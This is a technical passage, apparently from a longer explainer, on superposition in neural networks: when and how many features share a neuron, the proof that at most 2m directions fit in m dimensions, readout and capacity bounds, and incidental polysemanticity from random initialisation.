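Dropping feature 2 means setting w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0, which gives a loss of k − 1. The best equal split sets both squared weights to (k − 1)/(k + 1), which gives a loss of 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). This is lower than k − 1 exactly when k > 3. At k = 3, the loss depends only on w₁² + w₂², so every way of dividing the neuron between the two features is equally good.

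Scherlis and colleagues derive the general result from a feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension that it uses. Capacity is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 1/2 for each member of an equal antipodal pair and 0 for an ignored feature. Above a kurtosis of 3, extra capacity has diminishing returns, so it is worth dividing a dimension among features until a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for each of them. At or below 3, the returns do not diminish, and it is best to give each of the D most important features one of the D available dimensions and ignore the rest.

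Sparsity matters here only because it raises a feature's kurtosis. If a feature fires with probability p and its non-zero values have mean zero and kurtosis K, its overall kurtosis is K/p. Sharing a neuron helps when this exceeds 3. If the non-zero values are uniformly distributed between −a and a, K is 9/5, so sharing helps when p is below 0.6. If they are always ±a, K is 1, and p must be below 1/3. If they are normally distributed, K is 3, and sharing helps at any p below 1.

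The thresholds of 0.6 and 4/7 are close, but features share neurons for different reasons in the two models. In the ReLU model, the two features need weights of opposite signs so that the ReLU can remove false readings. In the quadratic model, the signs of the weights have no effect on the loss, and there is no false term to remove when one feature fires alone.

When kurtosis is high, a feature's capacity in the quadratic model rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its importance grows, while in the ReLU model it stays near 1/2 over a large region, presumably because of antipodal pairs. Scherlis and colleagues trained both models with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU activations (GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU). The diagram for their own model kept the same general shape across activations, with a sharp switch at mild sparsity and a smoother one at higher sparsity. With six features in three dimensions,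 a feature in the model from *Toy Models of Superposition* sometimes shared dimensions even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, which did not happen in their model.

Shi and colleagues warn against treating the fourth-moment threshold as a general criterion for superposition. The threshold assumes independent features with mean zero and a particular quadratic loss, and it describes the best solution, which training may not reach.

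### How the assumptions move the threshold

Shi and colleagues work through an on/off example, in which features are always 0 or 1. If both features in an antipodal pair fire together, the model makes two full-size errors, so the expected loss is 2p², where p is the firing rate. Ignoring one feature and always outputting zero for it gives an expected loss of p, so sharing the neuron is better when p is below 1/2. They point out that outputting the feature's mean would be a better baseline. This reduces the loss from dropping a feature to p − p² and lowers the threshold to 1/3. The baseline matters even more when feature values are uniform. If the model has no bias and outputs zero for the dropped feature, dropping it gives an expected loss of p/3, and the antipodal pair does better at every firing rate below 1.

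The table lists the thresholds for two equally important features and one dimension.

| Feature values | Alternative to sharing | Sharing wins below | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | Drop one, output its mean | 0.571 | Worked example |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | Drop one, output zero | 1 | Worked example |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | Average both, no bias | 0.582 | Gerraty |
| 0 or 1 | Drop one, output zero | 0.5 | Shi and colleagues |
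| 0 or 1 | Drop one, output its mean | 0.333 | Worked example |
| Uniform, −a to a, quadratic model | Drop one | 0.6 | Scherlis and colleagues |

A penalty on large weights also changes the comparison. The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* repeats the two-feature experiment with a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This penalty is twice as large for an antipodal pair as for a single stored feature. As the penalty grows, the region where the two features share a neuron shrinks, and a new region appears where the model stores nothing. The post's diagrams from trained models are noisy and do not match the calculated ones perfectly.

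In the worked example with a penalty of λ(w₁² + w₂²), sharing the neuron beats dropping one feature and outputting its mean only when λ < p/3 − 7p²/12. The right-hand side is at most 1/21, so a λ above about 0.048 rules out this antipodal pair at every firing rate. With λ = 0.01, sharing is better only at firing rates between about 0.03 and 0.54. Below 0.03, collisions are extremely rare, but the second feature also fires so seldom that storing it reduces the error by less than its weight adds to the penalty. A model trained with weight decay may therefore leave out very rare features even though they would cause almost no interference.

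## How many features one neuron can carry

Two rarely active features can share a neuron with little added error. How many more can share it depends on how one counts them and on how the network reads them back.

One common way to count is to divide the number of features by the number of dimensions, which gives an average for the whole layer. Another is to count the features that use a single neuron. If *n* features share *m* neurons and each feature uses *s* of them, the average neuron carries *ns/m* features. So in a layer with two features per dimension, neurons carry two features on average if each feature uses one neuron, but ten if each feature uses five.

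### The limit of two per dimension

In the basic toy model with tied weights, directions of length 1 and no bias, suppose only one feature fires at a time. When feature *i* fires with value x, the output for feature *j* is ReLU(x wᵢ·wⱼ). Feature *i*'s own output is x, because wᵢ has length 1. All the other outputs should be zero, which requires wᵢ·wⱼ to be zero or negative for every pair, so any two directions must be at least 90 degrees apart.

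At most 2m non-zero vectors in *m* dimensions can satisfy this condition, a result that R. A. Rankin published in 1955. Naszódi and Polyanskii (2019), in *Perron and Frobenius meet Carathéodory*, prove it using eigenvalues. A more elementary proof removes one vector at a time:

1. **Start with one dimension.** The vectors are then just non-zero numbers. Two numbers with the same sign have a positive product, so there can be at most one positive and one negative number.
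2. **Project out one vector.** In *m* dimensions, pick one of the vectors and call it u, scaled to length 1. From every other vector v, subtract the part that lies along u, which leaves v′ = v − (v·u)u. The remainders lie in the m − 1 dimensions orthogonal to u.
3. **Check the inner products.** For two remainders v′ and z′, v′·z′ = v·z − (v·u)(z·u). Both v·u and z·u are zero or negative, so their product is zero or positive. Therefore v′·z′ is no larger than v·z, and the condition still holds.
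4. **Count the vectors that vanish.** A remainder is zero only if v was a negative multiple of u. Two such vectors would have a positive inner product with each other, so at most one can vanish.

Each step removes one dimension and at most two vectors, u and possibly one opposite to it. Repeating the step until one dimension is left gives the limit of 2m vectors.

Antipodal pairs along the axes reach this limit, with two features per dimension. The proof also shows that, up to rotation, this is the only arrangement of unit vectors that does. With 2m vectors, the proof has to remove two at every step, whichever vector u it starts with, so the set must contain the opposite of every vector. Every other vector must then have a zero or negative inner product with both u and −u, which makes it orthogonal to u. Kuperberg, in *An extremum property characterizing the n-dimensional regular cross-polytope*,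 obtains the same arrangement by placing 2m points in an *m*-dimensional ball to maximize the smallest distance between any two.

If every pair of directions must be *more* than 90 degrees apart, the limit falls to m + 1. The equilateral triangle reaches this limit in two dimensions and the regular tetrahedron in three. Neither arrangement needs a bias when one feature fires alone, but the triangle stores only 1.5 features per dimension and the tetrahedron only 1.33.

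### How the readout changes the count

The limit of two assumes a ReLU in the readout. Shi and colleagues calculate what happens without it for an antipodal pair of on/off features with firing rate p. The best linear readout explains exactly half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 99% when p is 1%. If carrying a feature means the readout explains at least 90% of its variance, this neuron carries two features with the ReLU and none without it.

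A more powerful decoder can also recover some inputs on which the ReLU readout fails. Suppose features 1 and 2 in the triangle both fire with value 1. The ReLU readout gives 0.5 for each and zero for feature 3. But if we can assume that at most two features are active, the activations determine both values exactly, because the activation point lies between directions 1 and 2 and only one combination of those directions produces it.

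No decoder can recover the feature values from the two-dimensional representation once all three features may be active. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* illustrates this by letting the three directions stand for red, green and blue. A dark red with the values (1/3, 0, 0) then has the same representation as a salmon colour with the values (1, 2/3, 2/3). The three directions add up to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours doesn't change the representation. An antipodal pair is worse, since different inputs can share a representation even when only two features are active.

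### Shapes in trained models

To see which arrangements training produces, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, varying the firing rate that all features shared. As features became rarer, the number of features per dimension rose unevenly, staying close to one over one range of firing rates and close to two over another. Antipodal pairs accounted for the plateau near two.

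The individual features formed several small geometric shapes:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 2.67 |

Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere as they repel each other. A large layer can contain many copies of a shape in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so features in different copies don't interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions could form two pyramids joined at a triangular base, which is a triangle in two dimensions plus an antipodal pair in the third. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this tidy geometry is at least partly specific to their toy model.

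The pentagon and the square antiprism have more than two features per dimension, so some of their directions must be less than 90 degrees apart. The model needs a negative bias for these arrangements.

### What a negative bias costs

The earlier pentagon calculation extends to *n* directions in two dimensions that point to the corners of a regular polygon. Neighbouring unit vectors have inner product c = cos(360°/n). If each direction has squared length 1/(1 − c) and the bias is −c/(1 − c), a feature that fires alone with value 1 gets a reading of 1, and its neighbours get zero. If it fires alone with a smaller value t, its reading is (t − c)/(1 − c) when t is above c and zero otherwise, so the model loses every activation weaker than c.

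If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the average squared error when a feature fires alone is

∫₀ᶜ t² dt + ∫꜀¹ [c(1 − t)/(1 − c)]² dt = c³/3 + c²(1 − c)/3 = c²/3

When the model drops a feature, it outputs zero for that feature, which gives an average squared error of 1/3 when the feature fires. Storing the feature in the polygon therefore causes only a fraction c² of the squared error that dropping it would.

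| Directions in two dimensions | Features per dimension | Activations lost below | Error compared with dropping the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 10% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 12 | 6 | 0.87 | 75% |

If features are so rare that collisions hardly matter, arranging five of them in a pentagon produces about as much loss as dropping half a feature. That is better than storing four exactly and dropping the fifth. With six features, a hexagon produces as much loss as dropping 1.5 features, while a pentagon that leaves out the sixth produces as much as dropping 1.48. The pentagon's advantage over the larger polygon grows as more features are added. This comparison doesn't show that the pentagon is the best arrangement, because it assumes a bias that removes every false reading, and a trained model might do better by allowing small ones.

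On/off features have no weak activations for the bias to cut off. If only one feature fires at a time and each has its own direction of length 1, a ReLU readout with a suitable bias can identify the active feature, however many features there are. This follows from a general criterion in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. In practice, precision limits the number of features. With 1,000 directions evenly spaced in a plane, the active feature's reading before the bias is only 0.00002 higher than its neighbours' readings.

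### Separate weights for storing and reading

The proof of the 2m limit also depends on tied weights. With separate weights, and still no bias, three dimensions are enough to store any number of graded features, provided that only one fires at a time. Again, this is a worked example. Place *n* angles θ₁, θ₂, … evenly around a circle and let c = cos(360°/n) as before. Store feature *i* along (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ, 1), and read it with the weights

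(cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ, −c)/(1 − c)

When feature *i* fires alone with value x, its own reading is x(1 − c)/(1 − c) = x. The reading for any other feature *j* is x[cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) − c]/(1 − c), which is zero if *j* is a neighbour of *i* and negative otherwise. The third dimension holds x, so it acts like a bias that scales with x and doesn't reduce weak activations to zero.

One drawback is that the reading weights become very large. With 100 features, the factor 1/(1 − c) is about 507, so small errors in the activations become large errors in the readings. The code also fails when two features fire together. If they are equally active and not neighbours on the circle, they push each other's readings below zero, and both disappear.

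The storage directions in this example are never more than 90 degrees apart, and neighbours are almost parallel. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that a linear readout only needs each feature's reading direction to be nearly orthogonal to the storage directions of the *other* features. The storage directions don't have to be nearly orthogonal to one another. The paper constructs cases where the storage directions are all nearly parallel to one another, as are the reading directions, and the features are still readable. Large overlaps between storage directions therefore don't show that a layer confuses its features.

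### Codes that use several neurons

A hidden ReLU also lets features share neurons in another way. Each feature can activate its own set of neurons, with strong negative weights silencing the rest. The smallest example with some symmetry has four neurons, which form six pairs, so six features can have one pair each. Each feature has weights of 0.707 on its own pair and −0.707 on the other two neurons. The model uses the same weights for storing and reading, and has no biases.

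Suppose the feature on neurons 1 and 2 fires alone with value x. The hidden ReLU removes the negative values, so the activations are (0.707x, 0.707x, 0, 0). There are three kinds of reading:

- The active feature has a reading of 0.5x + 0.5x = x, which is exact.
- A feature that shares one neuron with it, such as the one on neurons 1 and 3, has a reading of 0.5x − 0.5x = 0.
- The feature on neurons 3 and 4 has a reading of −0.5x − 0.5x = −x, which the output ReLU sets to zero.

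Each neuron belongs to three pairs, so it is active for three features, but it carries all six if we count by weights. Yet the layer holds only 1.5 features per dimension, well below the limit of two. The six directions form three antipodal pairs that are not aligned with the neuron axes. For example, the feature on neurons 3 and 4 has the opposite direction to the one on neurons 1 and 2.

The same weights work for more neurons, with one feature for each pair. A layer of *m* neurons then carries m(m − 1)/2 features, with m − 1 on each neuron. Five neurons give ten features, with four on each neuron, as in the sparsest networks that Elhage and colleagues trained with a hidden ReLU. Six neurons give 15 features, exceeding the 2m limit of 12. The proof of that limit no longer applies because the hidden ReLU removes the negative part of the active feature's direction before the readout, so two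 directions can have a positive inner product without causing a false reading.

Assigning each feature a larger set of neurons increases the number of features per neuron much faster. Ten neurons have 252 subsets of five, and each neuron belongs to 126 of these. With weights of 0.447 inside a feature's set and −1.79 outside it, the model still gives the exact value of any feature that fires alone. So under these conditions the number of features per neuron has no fixed limit and depends on how many other neurons are available to tell the features apart. The architecture permits this construction, but training may not produce it.

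### What fails when two features fire together

When two features in the four-neuron code fire with values a and b, where b is smaller, the result depends on whether the features share a neuron.

If they do, like the features on neurons 1 and 2 and on neurons 1 and 3, their own readings are still exact, but the feature on neurons 1 and 4 gets a false reading of b. When a and b are both 1, the activations are (1.41, 0, 0, 0) and all three features that use neuron 1 have a reading of 1, so we can't tell from the activations which of the three is absent.

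Two features that share no neuron, such as one on neurons 1 and 2 and another on neurons 3 and 4, cancel like any antipodal pair, so both readings are too low by b.

Of the 15 ways to choose two of the six features, 12 share a neuron and three do not. As before, b² averages 1/6 for uniform values. Features that share a neuron produce one error of size b, and those that don't produce two, so the expected loss is roughly

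12p²/6 + 3 · 2p²/6 = 3p²

when p is low enough to ignore inputs with three or more active features. At a firing rate of 1%, this is about 0.0003. Giving four features a neuron each and dropping the other two costs about 0.0066, or 22 times as much. So a single neuron can usefully carry three features here, provided that collisions are rare.

Collisions do more damage in the larger code with ten neurons. Suppose two features share two of their five neurons and both fire with value 1. Each one's negative weights silence the three neurons that only the other uses, so only the two shared neurons stay active. All 56 features whose sets include both of these neurons then have a reading of 0.8, although only two of them are present.

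### Packing features into a single number

The readouts so far apply at most one ReLU to a weighted sum. A more flexible decoder can extract more, as in the earlier example of two on/off features with weights 1 and 2. Adding two more on/off features with weights 4 and 8 gives each of the 16 combinations a different total from 0 to 15.

A single ReLU cannot decode this total. The feature with weight 1 is present when the total is odd and absent when it is even, so the decoder's output for that feature would have to rise and fall repeatedly as the total increases. A ReLU applied to a multiple of the total plus a bias can only change in one direction, so the decoder needs at least one more layer. Elhage and colleagues accept that multilayer networks can store and retrieve information in non-linear codes, but they suspect that such codes are generally inefficient for neural networks.

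How many features fit into one number also depends on its precision. Shi and colleagues point out that a layer's number of dimensions does not limit how many messages it can distinguish unless precision is also limited. If a coordinate lies between −1 and 1 and the decoder can distinguish steps of 0.01, the coordinate has 201 possible values. That is enough for seven on/off features in any combination (128 combinations), or for 200 features if at most one fires at a time.

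### How many features a whole layer can hold

The sharing codes above often fail when two features are active at once, and a language model presumably has many active features at once. For a large layer, it is therefore more useful to ask how many neurons it needs if up to *k* of its *n* features can be active together.

With suitable feature directions, a non-linear decoder from compressed sensing can exactly recover every list of n feature values with at most k non-zero entries from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k). Of all the lists that could have produced the observed activations, the decoder outputs the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Solving this optimisation problem for every input takes much more computation than the single weighted sum that a neuron in the next layer uses to read a feature.

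Garg and colleagues studied how many neurons are needed for a fixed linear readout to recover all *n* features. Each reading must be within ε of the feature's true value for every input with at most *k* active features and values between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, they prove that a number of neurons proportional to *k*² log *n* is enough, and that at least a constant multiple of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*) is necessary when *k* is small compared with *n*.

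The sufficient number of neurons comes from choosing feature directions at random. If every pair of directions has an inner product smaller than ε/k in size, then *k* active features can together change any reading by less than ε. Garg and colleagues show that *n* random directions with coordinates of +1/√m or −1/√m meet this condition with positive probability if the number of neurons, *m*, exceeds about 4k² ln(n)/ε². For a million features, ten active at once and an error below 0.5, this gives about 22,000 neurons, or 45 features per neuron. Increasing the number of features to a billion raises this number of neurons by half, to about 33,000, while doubling the number of active features to 20 quadruples it.

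To establish how many neurons are necessary, the proof has to rule out every choice of storage and reading directions when there are fewer. The first step is to show that with too few neurons, any sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. There must then be so many interfering pairs that at least 2k features interfere with the reading of a single feature. At least k of these push that reading the same way, and when those features all fire together, the error exceeds ε.

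Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout does not remove the roughly quadratic dependence on *k*. Garg and colleagues prove this for on/off features, where the readout has to be positive exactly when a feature is present. The ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if a ReLU readout can separate inputs with the feature from inputs without it, a threshold on the linear reading can too. A ReLU still helps greatly with antipodal pairs, where the benefit is in how accurately the readout recovers values on average.

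Requiring success on every input is also strict. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* gives an example with 50 on/off features in 25 dimensions, in which the inner product of any two directions is either 1/7 or −1/7. With *k* active features, an absent feature can read as high as k/7, and a present one as low as 1 − (k − 1)/7. A threshold always separates present features from absent ones when *k* is at most 3. But for one input with six active features, a threshold of 6/7 identifies all six, because some of the interference cancels.

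If features fire at random, such cancellation occurs for most inputs. The paper proves that, for suitable directions, a ReLU readout with a bias then identifies the active features with high probability when their expected number is well below m/log n. Guarantees that hold for every input extend only to around √m active features.

| Readout | Requirement | Neurons needed, up to constant factors | Source |
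|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | Exact values for every input | k log(n/k) is enough | Compressed sensing |
| Linear | Values within a fixed error for every input | k² log n is enough, (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary | Garg and colleagues |
| ReLU with bias | Which on/off features are active, for every input | k² log n is enough with random directions | *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* |
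| ReLU with bias | Which on/off features are active, for most random inputs | k log n is enough with suitable directions | *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* |

None of these results gives a useful count for an individual neuron. In the random construction, every feature has a non-zero weight of the same size on every neuron. If we count non-zero weights, each neuron in the 22,000-neuron example carries all million features, even though it contributes less than 0.005% of the squared length of each feature's direction. When features are spread this widely, a count per neuron needs a rule for how much a neuron must contribute to a feature to count as carrying it.

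### A count in a trained language model

The same difficulty arises with real networks. Anders (2024), in *How polysemantic can one neuron be?*, studied a two-layer language model with 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple short stories. He trained a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 32,768 features on the activations of the model's last MLP layer. About 30 of these features were active per token (a word or part of a word). Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction increased the model's loss by about 25%, compared with 115% for setting them to zero, so the dictionary captured much but not all of what the layer did.

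Each dictionary feature has a direction in the space of neuron activations. Anders squared the coordinates of each direction and recorded which neuron had the largest share of the total. Many neurons had the largest share for only a handful of features, but neuron 703 had it for 475, or 1.4% of the dictionary.

The figure of 475 could be too high or too low, depending on how much of a feature a neuron must have to carry it. The method counts a feature toward the neuron where its direction has the largest coordinate, however small that coordinate is. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the largest coordinate of a random direction typically has only about 1% of the squared length. The method would count a feature with 2% of its squared length on neuron 703 if no other neuron had more, but not one with 45% on neuron 703 and 46% on another neuron.

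Anders labelled about 100 of the 475 features with the largest activations, and 50 that pointed most strongly towards neuron 703. The first group was fairly easy to interpret, but neuron 703 held little of those features' squared length. Features with a significant share of their squared length on the neuron were harder to interpret. For most of the features he examined, even the top ten neurons together held no more than half of the squared length.

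The dictionary also adds uncertainty because its entries, unlike the coordinates of a toy model's input, are estimates. A sparse autoencoder can split one feature of the network into several entries. Several of the features Anders found on neuron 703 responded to the opening "Once upon a time", and many others related to happiness or excitement. To count *unrelated* features, one would first have to merge such entries.

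## Which features end up sharing a neuron

When a layer has fewer neurons than features, some features must share a neuron or be left out. Which ones do depends on how much each feature contributes to the loss, how often it fires together with the others, and the random weights at the start of training. Those starting weights can lead two features to share a neuron even when the layer has neurons to spare.

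### Dividing a limited number of dimensions

Scherlis and colleagues treat the problem as one of dividing a budget. A feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it uses, lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities in a layer of D dimensions add up to at most D. The loss is lowest when no small transfer of capacity from one feature to another would reduce it further. Each feature then falls into one of three groups:

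- Ignored features have no capacity, because even a first small amount would reduce the loss by less than the same amount does elsewhere.
- Fully represented features have a whole dimension each, because taking a little away would cost more than any other feature could gain.
- Sharing features have part of a dimension each, and a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for all of them.

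This argument assumes only that extra capacity never raises the loss and that some set of feature directions achieves every permitted division.

In their quadratic model, the division has an explicit formula. If the kurtosis k is above 3, a sharing feature with importance v has the capacity

C = [(k − 1)v/λ − 2]/(k − 3)

The number λ is whatever value makes the capacities add up to D. Features with importance above λ get a whole dimension, and those below 2λ/(k − 1) get no capacity.

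One example has two dimensions and five features with importances 10, 2, 1, 1 and 0.1. If a feature's non-zero values are uniform between −a and a, its kurtosis is 1.8 divided by its firing rate, or 18 at a rate of 10% and 180 at 1%.

| Importance | Capacity when features fire 10% of the time | Capacity when features fire 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
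| 1 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

At a firing rate of 10%, the model ignores every feature with an importance below 0.38. At 1%, this threshold falls to 0.04, and the fifth feature gets a small share. Among the sharing features, the most important can be at most (k − 1)/2 times as important as the least important. This maximum is 8.5 at a firing rate of 10% and almost 90 at 1%, so features that fire less often can share a neuron despite larger differences in importance.

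The formula gives how much capacity each feature gets, but not which features share a neuron. To work that out, Scherlis and colleagues studied the geometry of layers that use all their capacity. The feature directions in such a layer always divide into mutually orthogonal blocks, so a feature can interfere only with others in its block. An antipodal pair is a block with two features in one dimension, and if the block lies along a neuron axis, that neuron is bisemantic.

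The size of the blocks depends on the architecture. The autoencoders that Elhage and colleagues trained often have many small blocks, so one can choose axes on which each neuron carries only a few features. In the quadratic model, all the sharing features belong to one large block, and they spread over many neurons however one rotates the axes. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for the standard toy model. When a layer's capacity is full, each feature lies in a single eigenspace of the matrix WWᵀ (a subspace that the matrix stretches by a single factor), and features in different eigenspaces do not interfere.

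### When firing rates differ

The capacity formula assumes that all features fire equally often. When rates are unequal, a rare feature differs from an unimportant one because, although both contribute little to the loss, the rare feature also takes part in few collisions.

The earlier formulas for an antipodal pair show that a rare feature's importance affects whether it is worth adding to an occupied neuron, but its exact firing rate hardly does. The rate matters more when several features could fill the same place, because storing a common feature reduces the total loss more than storing a rare one.

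Guo and colleagues studied this competition in their autoencoders with 10,000 features. When features fired at equal rates, the narrow models that dropped some features had a *partial representation*, in which the dropped features' directions had lengths near zero and the others had lengths around 1. Wide models had a *full representation*, with similar lengths for all features. When 50 features were active on average, models with 350 or more dimensions represented all 10,000. Even the partial representations held more features than dimensions, so some features shared dimensions while others were dropped.

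The transition occurs because interference falls as the layer gets wider, while the loss from dropping a feature does not depend on the width. If E of n features are active on average, the width needed to represent all n grows roughly as E log(n/E). Below this width, the data does not determine which features a model drops, because all features have the same statistics.

Guo and colleagues then made the firing rates fall as a power law, so that the rate of feature *i* was proportional to i^(−ε). A larger exponent ε makes the rates more unequal. With 10 features active on average, they found the following:

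- Narrow models were more likely to represent common features than rare ones.
- The layer had to be wider before the model represented everything, because the rarest features came last.
- The loss at a given width was lower than with equal rates, because common features took up more of the available dimensions and suffered less interference.

Among the features the model represented, common ones had shorter directions than rare ones and biases that were less negative. A feature with little interference needs less of a negative bias to remove false readings, and so less extra length to compensate for that bias. In the quadratic model, by contrast, a sharing feature's squared length is proportional to its capacity. The length of a feature's direction can therefore show whether a model represents the feature, but it is a poor guide to how much of the layer the feature uses.

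Guo and colleagues' theory for unequal rates predicts the direction of these effects but overestimates their size. It assumes small differences between rates, but even at ε = 0.2 the most common feature fired about five times as often as the average one. The division into represented and dropped features also becomes unclear when the rates are very unequal. It persisted up to an exponent of about 1, but at an exponent of 2, with one feature active on average, the lengths fell gradually from the most common feature to the rarest.

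### Features that fire together

The firing rates of two features determine the probability that they fire together only if they fire independently. For the general case, Guo and colleagues calculated the expected error from placing a new feature opposite one that the model already stores, which is the probability that both fire multiplied by the average error when they do. This expected error differs greatly between features that never fire together and features that always do.

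Two features that never fire together can share a neuron as an antipodal pair without error, however common they are. For example, each could fire on 40% of inputs. If the two features always fire together, at a rate p and with independent uniform values, the pair has a loss of p/3. Dropping one feature and outputting its mean gives a smaller loss, p/3 − p²/4, so an antipodal pair is never worthwhile for such features.

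Elhage and colleagues found that small trained models tended to assign opposite directions to features that never fired together and orthogonal directions to features that always fired together.

Each orthogonal direction needs its own dimension, and a crowded layer may not have enough. In the worked example, it is then better to give both features the same direction than opposite directions. With both weights at 0.71 on one neuron, each output equals the average of the two values. The loss is p/12, a quarter of the loss for the antipodal pair. If the two features also always have the same value, the loss is zero, though they are then arguably a single feature. Guo and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which all features fire together or not at all and one direction is enough to record whether they are active.

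How often two features fire together depends on their firing rates as well as their correlation. Two independent features that each fire on half of all inputs are uncorrelated, but they fire together on a quarter of inputs. Two features that fire on the same 1% of inputs are almost perfectly correlated if their values vary little, but they fire together on only that 1%. The first pair would therefore collide far more often if it shared a neuron.

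*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) makes the same distinction for sparse autoencoders, and attributes their polysemanticity to a high probability of features firing together rather than to positive correlation. The effect is the opposite of the one in the toy model, where frequent collisions increase the loss from an antipodal pair. A sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct its input from a code of limited capacity, and presumably it needs less of that capacity if it uses one unit for features that often appear together.

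In real networks, features may also share dimensions because they are related. Ivanov and colleagues give the days of the week as an example, since a shared subspace can represent their cyclic order. They contrast this with "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", which could share dimensions because they almost never appear in the same text. A bisemantic neuron carries two unrelated features, so only the second kind of sharing can produce one.

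### Pairing common features with rare ones

Suppose four equally important features fire independently at rates of 0.4, 0.3, 0.02 and 0.01, and a layer has two neurons. If each neuron holds an antipodal pair, there are three ways to pair the features. As derived earlier, each pair's loss is a third of the product of its rates, so the best pairing has the lowest sum of products. This is again a worked example, not a published result.

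| Pairs | Sum of rate products | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 with 0.01, 0.3 with 0.02 | 0.004 + 0.006 = 0.010 | 0.0033 |
| 0.4 with 0.02, 0.3 with 0.01 | 0.008 + 0.003 = 0.011 | 0.0037 |
| 0.4 with 0.3, 0.02 with 0.01 | 0.120 + 0.0002 = 0.120 | 0.0401 |

The best arrangement pairs the most common feature with the rarest. Pairing the two common features with each other and the two rare ones with each other has a loss twelve times as high. That loss also exceeds the loss of about 0.0099 from giving each common feature its own neuron and dropping the rare ones.

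The same rule holds for any rates. If a is greater than b and c is greater than d, then

(ac + bd) − (ad + bc) = (a − b)(c − d)

The right-hand side is positive, so pairing the larger of a and b with the larger of c and d gives a higher sum. In a longer list of features, repeating such exchanges eventually pairs the most common feature with the rarest, the second most common with the second rarest, and so on.

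A trained network may not end up with this pairing. The two best arrangements differ in loss by only 0.0003, so training only weakly pushes the network toward the better one. Moving from one to the other can also be difficult. If the two rare features swap places by rotating through the quarter-circle between them, at some point they share a direction, and each produces a false reading whenever the other fires. Even with shortened directions, these false readings add about 0.005 to the loss, more than the total loss of either arrangement. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, so it may leave the second-best pairing in place.

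The evidence from trained models is indirect. Guo and colleagues cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that the directions of common features tend to have small, nearly equal overlaps with one another. This fits the example's main prediction that common features should tend not to share neurons with each other. It does not show that each common feature shares a neuron with a particular rare one, and a wide layer, where every feature overlaps slightly with many others, may have no distinct pairs.

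### Sharing by chance

Two features can end up sharing a neuron even when the layer has at least as many neurons as features. Researchers call this incidental polysemanticity because it results from random starting weights and the course of training rather than from a shortage of neurons.

The demonstration uses an autoencoder with *n* features and *m* neurons, where *m* is at least *n*. The autoencoder has tied weights, a ReLU on the output and no biases. It is trained with an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. Exactly one feature fires on each input, always with value 1.

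As in the proof of the 2m limit, the reconstruction is then perfect if every direction has length 1 and no two directions have a positive inner product. A model can achieve this by giving each feature its own neuron or by putting two features on one neuron with weights of +1 and −1. The L1 penalty is the same in both cases, so using separate neurons does not lower the loss.

Which features share a neuron depends on a competition among each feature's weights. Each feature starts with small random weights on all the neurons. Reducing the feature's reconstruction error makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the L1 penalty shrinks all the weights at the same speed. A weight therefore grows only if it is above a threshold. Once the two effects roughly balance, this threshold is the sum of the feature's squared weights divided by the sum of their absolute values.

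Suppose a feature has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on two neurons and zero elsewhere. The threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71, so the weight above it grows and the weight below it shrinks. This raises the threshold, and eventually only one weight is left. With many neurons, the smallest weights disappear first, and the threshold rises as they do. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the strength of the penalty. The weight that was largest at the start is the most likely to remain.

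Two features collide if their largest starting weights are on the same neuron, which has a probability of 1/m. What happens next depends on the signs of these weights:

- If the signs are the same, each feature produces a false reading for the other. Reducing this interference pushes both weights down, and only the larger one survives. The other feature has to use a different neuron.
- If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the false readings. Nothing pushes the features apart, and both stay on the neuron.

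There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and about half of the collisions involve opposite signs. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore

n(n − 1)/2 · 1/m · 1/2 ≈ n²/(4m)

With 256 features, this predicts about 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and about 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range confirmed the trend, and the constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate. The layer would need about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature, to reduce the expected number of shared neurons to one.

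The weights in these experiments all ended close to 0, 1 or −1. A neuron with such weights can carry at most one feature with a positive weight and one with a negative weight without causing false readings, so the shared neurons should be bisemantic.

The result requires the L1 penalty, which fixes the neuron axes and drives the competition that concentrates each feature on one neuron. But the penalty doesn't discourage two features from concentrating on the same neuron if they never fire together.

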